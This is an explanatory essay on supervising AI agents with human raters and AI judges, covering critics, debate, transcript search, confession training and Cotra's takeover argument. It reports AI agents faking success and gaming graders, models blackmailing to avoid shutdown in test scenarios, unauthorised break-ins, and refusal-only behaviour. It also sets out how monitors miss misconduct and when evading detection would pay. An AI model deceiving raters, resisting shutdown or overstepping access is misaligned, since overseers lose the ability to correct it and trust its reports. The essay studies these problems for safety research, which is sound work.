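OpenAI first tested AI help for raters on summaries of short texts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. In 2024 the company trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find bugs in code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and described them, so the trainers knew what a good critique should mention. On code with naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's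 critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that larger models in the 2022 research wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. Help from larger models is therefore worth having only if their criticism improves at least as fast as their mistakes become harder to spot.

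Pisupati and colleagues measured how often critiques of agent transcripts were right. Their human raters agreed with the best AI judge about the location of an error in about 88% of cases, and with its explanation in about 65%. So roughly one flag in eight was a false alarm, and nearly a quarter had the right location but a poor explanation. A rater loses a few minutes to each of these. But because the raters checked only flagged errors, the study can't show how many errors the judges missed, and missed errors matter more for safety.

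For example, suppose a rater working alone notices 40% of the billing agent's logins. A critic flags 80% of them, and the rater confirms 90% of those flags. Together they catch 80% of logins if the rater still searches the unflagged runs as carefully as before, and 72% if the rater stops searching whenever the critic finds nothing. Either rate is enough to push the agent away from the database at first. But the logins that the critic misses may have something in common, such as a query inside a script. If raters no longer search for those, training would again favour scripts.

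AI critiques can also narrow what people consider. Based on a small trial on reviews of scientific papers, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence while influencing which issues human supervisors attend to.

### Giving the critic an opponent

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Each side gains by exposing the other's false claims, so a lie should be less likely to succeed than when only one side speaks.

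*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test with people. Across five experiments, 507 people each chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is consistent with 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people. People started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken view of the wider topic. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so the adviser gave no measurable help. Accuracy was highest with a weighted vote among several people who had read the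 debate, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The paper describes the benefit as carrying over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had a similar result. Debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among people with mainstream beliefs, a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. An agent acts as a kind of single adviser in its final message, where it usually argues that the work went well. A rater who reads that message first may judge the run less accurately than one who reads it last.

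Debate helped AI judges less reliably. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps an AI judge. A model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding an independent critic improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejections of right answers hardly changed.

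The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the pairs where the critic did not help, judges checked much less after receiving its critique and treated its view as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provides most of the benefit at lower cost. If people behave like these judges, a rating tool should make the rater open the step that a critique cites before giving a verdict.

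Training may change how well debate works, because the debaters then learn what persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved debaters' mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), however, reports that debate training produced less gaming than ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts. In these debates, one model wrote a solution, a second criticised it, the first replied, and an AI judge decided.

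These debates were about facts, programs and puzzles. A debate over the billing run would probably be easy to judge, because the critic can quote both the login and the instruction that forbids it. Debate would help less with a 3,000-line rewrite, where checking one disputed claim could take the rater an hour.

### Searching thousands of transcripts

Organisations that test agents also have more transcripts than they can read, and they have published more than developers have about using software to search them. The UK AI Security Institute had 6,390 hacking transcripts. Its staff first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks, then counted messages and tool calls in the whole collection, searched for particular phrases, and had a language model label the messages in some of the transcripts.

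Simple counts revealed the most serious fault. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. The model used the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Without reading the transcripts, the AI Security Institute would have mistaken these refusals for a lack of skill. Several other agents gave up on difficult tasks. According to the Institute's summary, about 30% of their messages claimed, in effect, that they hadn't been given enough information.

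The language model's labels were cruder. The model read one message of commentary at a time, without the agents' tool calls, and chose from a fixed list of labels. Staff accepted its labels without validating them. A scan like this would miss the billing agent's login, because the login is a tool call that the agent never mentions and the instruction it breaks is in a different message.

Keyword searches can miss relevant transcripts. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of several testing organisations, describes a search of 1,247 transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed clear ones that used other words. Dubois and colleagues report that language models do better at this, but are more promising for explicit signs of gaming than for subtle ones and work best when people check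 their findings. The guide's examples use an open-source tool called Inspect Scout. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the UK institute built the tool with a company called Meridian Labs.

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, uses AI reviewers to look for cheating in its tests. It starts with "overzealous" reviewers that flag too much. Staff read the flagged passages, tighten the rules and run the reviewers again. Starting with too many flags makes sense because staff can discard a false alarm but will probably never see a violation that no reviewer flagged.

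CAISI's reviewers became much more reliable when staff gave them the intended solution to each task. Before that, they had trouble telling whether an agent had succeeded, and they mistook legitimate solutions for cheating. Clearer rules in the agents' instructions also reduced false alarms. A developer looking for unauthorised acts could similarly give the reviewer a list of the systems and files each agent may use.

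Zhao and colleagues measured how much knowing a task's instructions helps a monitor. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a coding run and decide whether the run had already passed the point of no return. Given only the task's name, it recognised 18.2% of the runs that had. Adding the task's main requirements raised this to 28.8%. For runs in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement, the share rose from 3% to 22%. Judging unfinished runs is harder than judging complete ones, but even with the requirements, the monitor missed more than three-quarters of these failures, which are the ones most like the billing agent's.

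### When a model writes the first draft

A model can fill in the whole rating form for a person to correct, instead of flagging passages, as Claude Opus 4.6 did for the 1,794 transcripts of Zhao and colleagues. The two annotators made the final decisions, but only after seeing the model's answers, and people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

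Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to choose which themes applied to short excerpts from community conversations, some unaided and others with labels suggested by a model. The suggestions saved no time. People averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although some of the extra time went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. People with suggestions felt more confident, and their labels moved significantly towards the model's. The same model's measured performance improved when the researchers graded it against these assisted labels.

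Testing an AI judge against labels it drafted could mislead a developer who wants to know whether the judge is good enough to replace human raters. Even if raters approved the labels, the judge's agreement with them partly reflects its influence on the raters. A reward model trained on these labels as human ratings could also learn the judge's mistakes.

Several interpretations of the themes were defensible, and people may resist a draft more when the transcript clearly contradicts it. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students corrected many of a model's wrong labels for tweets. But a reader can see a wrong label and disagree with it, whereas if the draft for the billing run leaves out the login, the reader must find the login unaided.

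*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a simple safeguard for labelling short texts, in which annotators see the model's labels only after choosing their own. The model still caught some cases that people had overlooked. This method improves accuracy but doesn't save time, because people do all the work they would have done without the model.

A cheaper option is to measure the bias on a sample. Labelling 90 of the 1,794 transcripts without drafts would take 60 hours at 40 minutes each and cost $1,200 at $20 an hour. Comparing these labels with the corrected drafts would show roughly how much the drafts change people's verdicts. The developer could also remove known violations from some drafts and count how often people add them back.

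### Letting the model give the verdict

Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges of whether a computer-using agent had completed its task. The final set contained 1,019 transcripts with human labels. Of these, 284 formed a hard subset, mostly cases on which the three student raters had disagreed. The last column of the table gives the cost of judging every run in a modest round of training.

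| Judge | Correct, all runs | Correct, hard runs | Hard failures caught | Cost of 51,200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | $4,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% | $2,300 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% | $68 |

At these prices, Claude Opus 4.8 costs about 8 cents per transcript, compared with an average of $1.80 in the earlier MAST study. Paying students $20 an hour to read all 51,200 transcripts, with one student spending 14 minutes on each, would cost about $240,000.

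The best judges are also nearly as accurate as a single student on this question. The students split on a quarter of the transcripts, with one student in the minority each time, so the average student agreed with the majority about 92% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the students' accuracy, because each student's vote helped form the majority. It would be hard to justify paying 60 times as much for one person to judge whether an everyday computer task succeeded.

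The judges did much worse at grading how well an agent's actions matched what the user had asked for, which is closer to a safety rating. Sun and colleagues averaged each judge's accuracy over the two grades human raters had given, so a judge that always gave the top grade would score 50%. GPT-5.5 did best with 58.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52.9%. AI judges can still be good at noticing some kinds of misconduct, as Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. But those commands were dangerous almost regardless of the task, whereas judging whether an agent did more than it was asked requires understanding the request.

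Adding more judges helped little. A majority vote of the best three improved on the best single judge by about one percentage point, because the judges tended to fail on the same transcripts. Rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts, which makes individual rewards noisy even when average accuracy is stable.

OS-Shepherd-9B, the cheapest judge in the table, is a small open model that Sun and colleagues trained on labels from other AI judges, keeping only transcripts on which strong judges agreed. Further training concentrated on failed runs that looked successful, because the team's human labels had shown that AI judges were too lenient. Before any of this training, the underlying model caught 14.1% of the hard failures. The human labels took 800 hours of work, worth $16,000 at $20 an hour, and helped to produce a judge that costs almost nothing per verdict.

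### Gaming the automatic graders

Every AI judge that Sun and colleagues tested erred most often by being too lenient, and two-thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks accepted as complete. When the researchers removed the agent's written reasoning and actions, leaving only the screenshots, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judges saw had much less effect. A judge that relies so heavily on the agent's own account is easy to fool with a confident claim of success.

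Zhao and colleagues found that coding agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, and that 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point where the run could no longer recover.

Suppose an agent has failed at a task. If it admits this, it earns 0. If it claims success, it earns 1 when the judge believes it and loses $P$ points when the judge doesn't. With a judge that catches a share $c$ of false claims, lying stops paying only when

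$$P > \frac{1-c}{c}$$

At the judges' catch rates for hard failures, the penalty has to exceed 0.43 points with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge and 0.74 with OS-Shepherd-9B. Qwen3-VL-30B, a small open model that caught 1.5% of hard failures, would need a penalty of about 66 points. Large penalties also punish honest agents, since even Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 30% of the real successes in the hard set. None of the agents had been trained against these judges. Such training would probably make the judges' rates worse, as it did for the human raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

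An agent's confident report can't change the result of a unit test, but the agent can pass the test without doing the work. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues describe an agent in training that learned to make its program quit before all the tests had run, which the grader counted as a pass. After the agent discovered this trick, training led it to use the trick on many tasks.

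Testing organisations see similar behaviour. CAISI describes a loophole in SWE-bench, where a project's stored history could reveal the solution. After searching its own logs for cheating, CAISI told agents not to look up answers to hacking exercises online. It also ruled that crashing the target with a generic attack, instead of exploiting the specified security flaw, would count as a failure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were likewise taking an automatically scored test, for which they had developed a universal cheat.

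CAISI's remedies for coding tests include extra tests hidden from the agent, cleaned project histories and no internet access. These fixes take little work once somebody has noticed the loophole, but that usually requires reading transcripts. A developer who replaces human ratings with unit tests therefore still needs people, or AI reviewers that people have checked, to find out how the agent passes.

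### Rewarding a confession

Another approach gets the information from the agent itself. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits in it reduces the reward for its answer.

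The billing agent would still earn full marks for its passing tests. If it were asked to confess, it would earn a further reward for admitting that it had used the live database against instructions. Lying would not increase its reward for the main task, and could forfeit the reward for honesty.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that stayed hidden depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases (an assumed figure), it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. Many of the confessions were already honest before the training, which improved them only modestly.

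Confessions reveal misconduct without discouraging it, because the agent keeps the reward it earned by breaking the rule. If the developer deducts points for whatever the agent admits, the agent again has an incentive to hide misconduct. A developer could use confessions only to decide which transcripts people read, but if the readers' verdicts lower the agent's reward, some of that incentive returns.

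An agent also can't confess to a breach it doesn't recognise. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the most common cause of the decisive mistake was an unchecked assumption about the task or the computer (30.7%). An agent that wrongly assumed it had permission to read customers' invoices could honestly report that it had followed every instruction.

### Dividing the work

Most of these methods leave people with less work than reading every transcript. In one, people write the rules and an AI judge applies them. CAISI's staff developed their rules this way, giving the reviewers examples of what did and didn't count as cheating and rewriting unclear rules after looking at cases where the reviewers disagreed. A few weeks of this work can cover millions of transcripts. But the developer has to trust the judge to apply the rules as people meant them, even when an agent argues for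 an exception. A trained agent will also exploit whatever the rules leave out.

Checking a random sample of transcripts requires less trust in the AI judge. If people rate the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, they can estimate and correct the judge's average error, whether it is careless or dishonest. The judge shouldn't choose the sample or be able to tell which transcripts people will read. However, a small sample will usually miss rare violations.

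AI models could also help correct ratings for what the rater couldn't see. To do this, the developer needs to know what the rater believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* suggests inferring those beliefs from the internal concepts of a large AI model. The proposal is still theoretical, and it depends on the model representing everything that matters to the rater and on there being a way to translate the model's concepts into the rater's.

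People can also settle disputes between AI judges. When Sun and colleagues built their training set, about 15% of transcripts failed their test of agreement. If people reviewed the same share of 51,200 verdicts, at 14 minutes each, the work would cost about $36,000, compared with $240,000 for reviewing them all. This could work well for judging success and failure, since at least one judge in the team's pool gave the right verdict on 99% of the benchmark's transcripts.

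The saving depends on the judges making different mistakes. When they all accept the same false claim, there is no dispute and no person sees the transcript. Using models from different developers may help, although every model family in the study was too lenient. The agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated through a message board, so a developer also can't assume that several AI systems will judge independently. People would therefore also have to read some of the undisputed transcripts. Reading one in a hundred would add about 435 readings and roughly $2,000.

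## Do rated transcripts make an AI safe where nobody is rating?

Suppose people and AI judges find nothing wrong in the billing agent's last 30,000 training transcripts. The agent may have learned to stay out of databases it has no permission to use, or it may have learned to stay out only when somebody is likely to read the transcript. Both would earn the same ratings, so the developer can't tell from the ratings which it learned. The difference matters once the agent works for thousands of customers and almost nobody reads its transcripts.

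Much simpler systems have the same ambiguity. In an example that OpenAI cites, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Nobody could tell from its training scores which habit it had learned, because both led to the coin. A language model could similarly learn to pursue its grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls such a model a reward-seeker. According to the same paper, unfinished versions of several leading models have reasoned about what their grader wants without special prompting. This isn't misconduct in itself, because a model can consider what its grader wants and still answer honestly.

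### A model that understands its raters

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra gave a detailed argument for expecting an agent that behaves well only while people control its rewards. She imagines a company that trains one model on a wide range of computer tasks, from games to business advice, with rewards that depend heavily on human judgment. She assumes that the company keeps building the most powerful models it can, that this method eventually produces a model able to do scientific research by itself, and that the company takes only obvious safety measures. She makes these assumptions to show what would happen without further precautions, and doesn't claim that the company would be so reckless or careless.

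The argument then goes like this:

1. The model understands its situation. It works with the people who rate it and does machine learning research itself, so it knows how its training works and what its raters tend to get wrong. Cotra compares it to a junior lawyer who knows that drinking with colleagues after work affects who makes partner.
2. Raters make consistent mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more than honesty. If the Catholic Church had trained the model in the 1400s, the model would have lost reward by reporting that the Earth goes round the Sun.
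3. Training favours whatever earns more. A model that works out what will please its raters, and does that whether or not it is honest, outscores a model that is always honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".
4. The company deploys many copies of the model, which do research so fast that people lose track of the details. The best way to get high rewards is then to seize control of them. A model that had come to want something else would also do better without people in charge of its training.

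The third step holds if deception gets higher ratings than honesty in even a few situations. If there were no such situations, the honest model and the one that only aims for high ratings would score the same, so the ratings still wouldn't favour the honest one.

Cotra thinks obvious safety measures don't remove the problem, because they change what pleases the raters but the model still benefits from pleasing them. More careful raters are harder to manipulate, but the model learns to manipulate careful raters. If the company stages temptations and punishes the model for giving in, the model has a reason to learn to tell when a temptation is staged.

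Punishing deception after discovering it has a similar weakness. Suppose that using the forbidden database raises the billing agent's expected reward by 0.4 if nobody notices, and lowers it by $P$ if somebody does. Breaking the rule pays whenever the chance of being caught is below

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + P}$$

That is 29% with a penalty of 1 point and about 4% with a penalty of 10 points. The heavier penalty makes violations rarer, but the violations that still benefit the model are the ones raters are least likely to find. Cotra concludes that punishing an early, failed attempt to seize power would probably teach the model to be more patient.

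The argument requires that the agent can tell when it is unlikely to be caught breaking the rule. Under the formula, a 10-point penalty would deter it everywhere if every run carried at least a 5% chance of detection and the agent could not predict which runs were riskier.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) provides some experimental support. It describes six training environments in which models could cheat and a monitor could detect only some of the cheating. Penalising the detected cheating nearly eliminated that kind, but left high rates of the kind the monitor couldn't detect. Discarding the detected runs had the same result.

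The paper's own method lets the model learn to cheat, but directs that learning into a separate part of the network, which the developers remove before deployment. Training did not penalize the model for being flagged by the monitor, so it had no incentive to avoid detection. After the removal, the model cheated less than under any other method in the comparison. The experiment supports Cotra's claim about punishment, though the model could have learned undetectable cheating by trial and error, without understanding its training. The experiment provides no evidence about whether a model that did understand its training would seize power.

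### Lying and getting caught lying

Since 2025, alignment researchers have also debated an argument with fewer premises. It applies to any reward that depends only on a model's visible actions and their visible effects, such as human ratings, reward models and unit tests. A penalty for lying can fall only on lies that somebody detects, so in practice it penalises getting caught. Over many runs, the rule "don't lie" sometimes reduces the agent's reward, while the rule "don't lie if anyone will notice" never does. Proponents therefore expect training to produce the second rule, even if the agent never thinks about reward.

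They don't expect more examples to help, because a reward model inherits its raters' blind spots and probably has others of its own. They also don't count on training to prefer a simple rule over one with an exception. Game-playing systems learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue, so an exception for unwatched rule-breaking should be easy to learn.

Planted temptations have the same weakness, according to this argument. A prisoner punished for several escape attempts still wants to leave, but he has learned which attempts fail. An agent caught by a fake unguarded password could likewise learn to recognise fakes.

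The argument predicts only what an agent would do if it were sure it could get away with misbehaving, and leaves open whether an agent will ever be sure of that. Its proponents also have in mind future systems that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. They think today's training on human ratings is too weak to produce an ambitious schemer, and they worry more about much heavier training on automatic checks.

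One proposed alternative is a reward that depends partly on what happens inside the model. People often feel guilty about things nobody will discover, and proponents suspect that the brain's reward system responds to thoughts as well as actions. A developer might, for example, penalise internal signs of an intention to deceive. But a detector of bad intentions makes mistakes too, and training against it could teach a model to hide those signs. This weakens the claimed advantage, though deceiving the detector and the raters at once should be harder than deceiving either alone. The detector that Wen and colleagues tried on their persuasive model did little better than guessing, so a developer couldn't have relied on it as a reward.

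### How strong is the pressure?

Critics of both arguments reply that oversight only has to be good enough to keep the agent from systematically exploiting its gaps. They add that AI assistants that improve along with the agent could help close those gaps.

A bad habit spreads much more slowly when the gap is small. Suppose raters miss forbidden logins in 2% of runs, and some agents learn to log in only in those. They gain 0.4 in one run out of fifty, an average advantage of 0.008. Under the simple training rule used earlier for hidden error messages, this habit would need about 570 rounds, instead of 23, to spread from 1% of runs to half of them. By then the developer may have collected fresh ratings, changed the tasks or stopped training, which supports the critics' objection to treating the outcome as certain. But the average advantage always favours the habit, so a longer training run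 would give it time to spread.

Another reply is that training can reinforce a secret plan only if the plan produces results before the rewards are counted, which today is usually by the end of the task. MONA shortens this period further by rewarding each step separately. Those who worry about secret plans answer that people plan decades ahead even though the rewards that shaped their brains came within moments. They also doubt that an agent limited to steps its overseer understands would be capable enough to compete.

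Cotra and her critics disagree about what a model learns first. Long before a model has learned how its training works, it earns reward for being useful and not hurting anyone, and those habits almost never lower its reward. A model that already does what its raters want may gain very little from reasoning about reward. Critics therefore expect helpfulness to become a large part of its goals, along with some tricks for cases where raters are wrong. Cotra accepts that a drive to help people would raise reward early on, but she argues that so would a drive to finish tasks quickly, or stranger drives that people wouldn't recognise. She considers it unwise to bet that training will settle on the helpful one.

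The disagreement is mainly about how often honesty and raters' approval conflict. If they conflict only when a rater makes a rare mistake, ratings put little pressure on the agent's early habits. If an agent could get a slightly higher rating on almost every complex task by leaving out something unflattering, the pressure is constant. In Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, the final report alone would have misled a rater in 55% of runs. This suggests that present agents have many such opportunities, but it can't show whether ratings taught the agents to take them.

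### From refusing in words to refusing in action

A gap in training can also make an agent unsafe, even if it isn't behaving strategically. Developers first used human ratings to train chatbots. The main safety lesson there was to decline harmful requests in writing, but an agent can do that and still carry out the request.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to access patient records, but calls a function that retrieves them when one is available. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a GPT-4o web-browsing agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful goals after people reworded the prompts, although it refused the same requests in chat. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer tests show the same pattern. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In some cases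 the gap amounted to 66% of the requests the model had refused in chat.

Access to tools seems in itself to make models less safe. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports substantially more violations when models could use tools, even on prompts they had fully refused as text-only chatbots. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that models were considerably less safe when given agent-style inputs, which add a role description, instructions for using tools and a list of the tools.

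These comparisons take a finished model and change its setting, so they can't isolate the effect of chat training. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) came closer to doing so with a small training experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would help. In a third of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also refused the request in writing in the same turn.

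The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges. The training data contained no tool calls, and none of its harmful requests appeared in the test.

| Model | Harmful requests where it fetched the page, before | Reduction after training | Harmless requests where it still fetched the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 20 points | 95–99% |
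| Hermes-3 | 85% | 55 points | 95–99% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 90% | 62 points | 95–99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | Some | 81% |

The other three models couldn't be used for the comparison, because two stopped using the tool even for harmless requests and one produced the same tool-call text over and over. In the three usable models, refusals learned in chat did carry over to actions, but the models still made many harmful calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, and the tool could only read pages, so we can't infer from this how a large model would treat a tool that sends money or deletes files.

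Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page for a harmful request, but when it didn't, it gave a harmful answer from memory 64.5% of the time. A rater who checked only the tool calls would have thought it the safest of the seven models.

### Teaching the reasons

In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which was chat without tools at the time. They believe that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

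Misbehaviour in the agent scenarios fell substantially when Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its chat-based safety training, even though the requests stayed the same and none of them required the tools.

The team also compared sets of training examples on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

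| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that discuss ethics and values | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples, nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

An AI judge had selected the examples behind the 15%, and all of them showed the right behaviour. Selecting examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning worked even worse, because that model was a poor judge of behaviour in these situations. A reward model trained on chat ratings may be similarly unreliable for scoring agents.

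The advice chats worked as well as the largest set of scenarios, although they had one twenty-eighth as much text and contained no agents. Careful answers mattered a great deal. When the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

These results support critics who think a model can generalise from good examples to something like good character. They also show that a model can score well in testing and still misbehave elsewhere. Training on scenarios that resembled the tests reduced misbehaviour in those tests but not in a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

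However, Anthropic was testing its own models in invented scenarios. Cotra had anticipated that when good behaviour carries over from one safety test to the next, the model may have become good, or it may have become better at recognising what safety tests have in common. The advice chats look so unlike the tests that simple memorisation can't explain their effect, but that doesn't show what a much more capable model would do.

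Character training may also fail to protect a model from bad incentives. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, character training, with one version based on rules and another on values. They then rewarded the model in coding environments where it could cheat. They measured cheating on new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only a cheat could pass. Character training didn't prevent the model from learning to cheat. This is some evidence that training a model to behave well won't make it resist faulty ratings, at least if the model is small.

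### What cheating teaches

A model that learns to exploit a grader might learn only that trick, or it might start to behave badly in general. In a November 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in coding environments from the company's production training, where cheating could earn full marks. As Golechha, Black and Bloom summarise the result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that discovered the cheats went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. After Anthropic applied ordinary chat-based safety training, the models behaved well in conversations like those in the training but still misbehaved in agent tasks.

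The second finding matters more for rated transcripts. A developer who rated the model's chat answers would have seen the problem disappear, even though it remained in situations that the safety training didn't cover. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a more general form of this danger, in which common interventions hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. The gap that Kutasov and colleagues describe, with safety training in one setting and temptation in another, would be enough to produce this pattern, so none of this proves that a model was hiding anything on purpose.

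Other researchers have had mixed results with the broader claim. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect outside a company's production system and succeeded only to some extent. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat in certain contexts and sometimes found new cheats in new environments, but showed no broader change of character. It seemed to pursue little beyond success or reward where these were fairly easy to get.

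How the developer presents cheating to the model also seems to matter. MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. It still cheated, but it didn't become misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar success with such instructions, but a related method failed. The researchers trained models on artificial documents until the models consistently described cheating as good, even under hostile questioning. After learning to cheat, these models were more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. A model's stated views about its conduct can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will affect it.

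Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a model in flawed graded environments and found that it misbehaved mainly when a grader was visible. This supports the idea that a model's conduct can depend on whether somebody is scoring it. But Cotra worries about the reverse, that a model will misbehave when nobody is scoring it. A grader that rewards cheating teaches a model to cheat in front of graders, and the model may behave better elsewhere. To support her prediction, an experiment would need a grader that usually catches misconduct and a model that misbehaves once that grader is gone.

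One proposed test is to train an agent with gullible raters and then, without warning, replace them with skeptical ones. If the agent has learned to manipulate the first group, the second should catch it before it can adapt. A developer could also tell half of the billing agents that a reviewer will see their logs and the other half that logging is off, while recording all of them with a tool they can't influence. If the agents told that logging is off made more unauthorised logins, that would be strong evidence that the agents behave better when they expect to be rated. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that they behave the same either way, because a capable agent might not believe that logging was off.

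### Mistakes that leave time to correct them

The danger of any remaining gap depends on what the agent can do in it. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file in one run out of 200. A developer who reads 600 transcripts has a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, and can then restore the files and add similar cases to the training. When mistakes are frequent and do little harm, developers can collect the examples they need to correct them. Cotra expects ordinary feedback to remove most everyday faults this way, including offensive speech and agents that delete an entire codebase.

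She doesn't expect it to work for a takeover. If an agent waits until it can prevent people from changing its rewards, the developer gets no failed first attempt to learn from. Reading a large random sample can put a limit on how often an agent breaks rules in ordinary runs, but it can't show what the agent would do with an opportunity that none of those runs contained. Nobody can safely stage a situation in which people really are at an AI's mercy. Better generalisation helps with most faults, but it would make this one worse if the agent generalises a habit of pleasing raters for as long as they are in control.

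Many serious acts are worse than deleting a file but fall short of a takeover. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later found no single root cause and acknowledged that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved by permitted means. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common in successive models, and suspects that newer training environments are the reason.

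The break-ins were harmful, but Anthropic could still investigate, retrain and test again. Optimists expect failures like these, which come early enough to learn from. Someone who accepts Cotra's argument would worry that models trained after such incidents learn to avoid the behaviour that exposed earlier models. Clean results on the new tests would be consistent with both views.

Developers can look for misconduct before it affects the public. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six companies that summer, searching for cases where an agent helped with something harmful or pursued aims of its own. Such a search can show that a model is capable of misconduct in some situation, but not how often that situation arises, and it can't rule out misconduct in situations the searchers didn't think of.

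A developer has good reason to prevent irreversible actions by limiting what the agent can do, without relying on training at all. A billing agent that never receives the live database's password can't misuse it, whatever it has learned about its raters. But some repairs need the live data, and an employee would have to do that part of the work.
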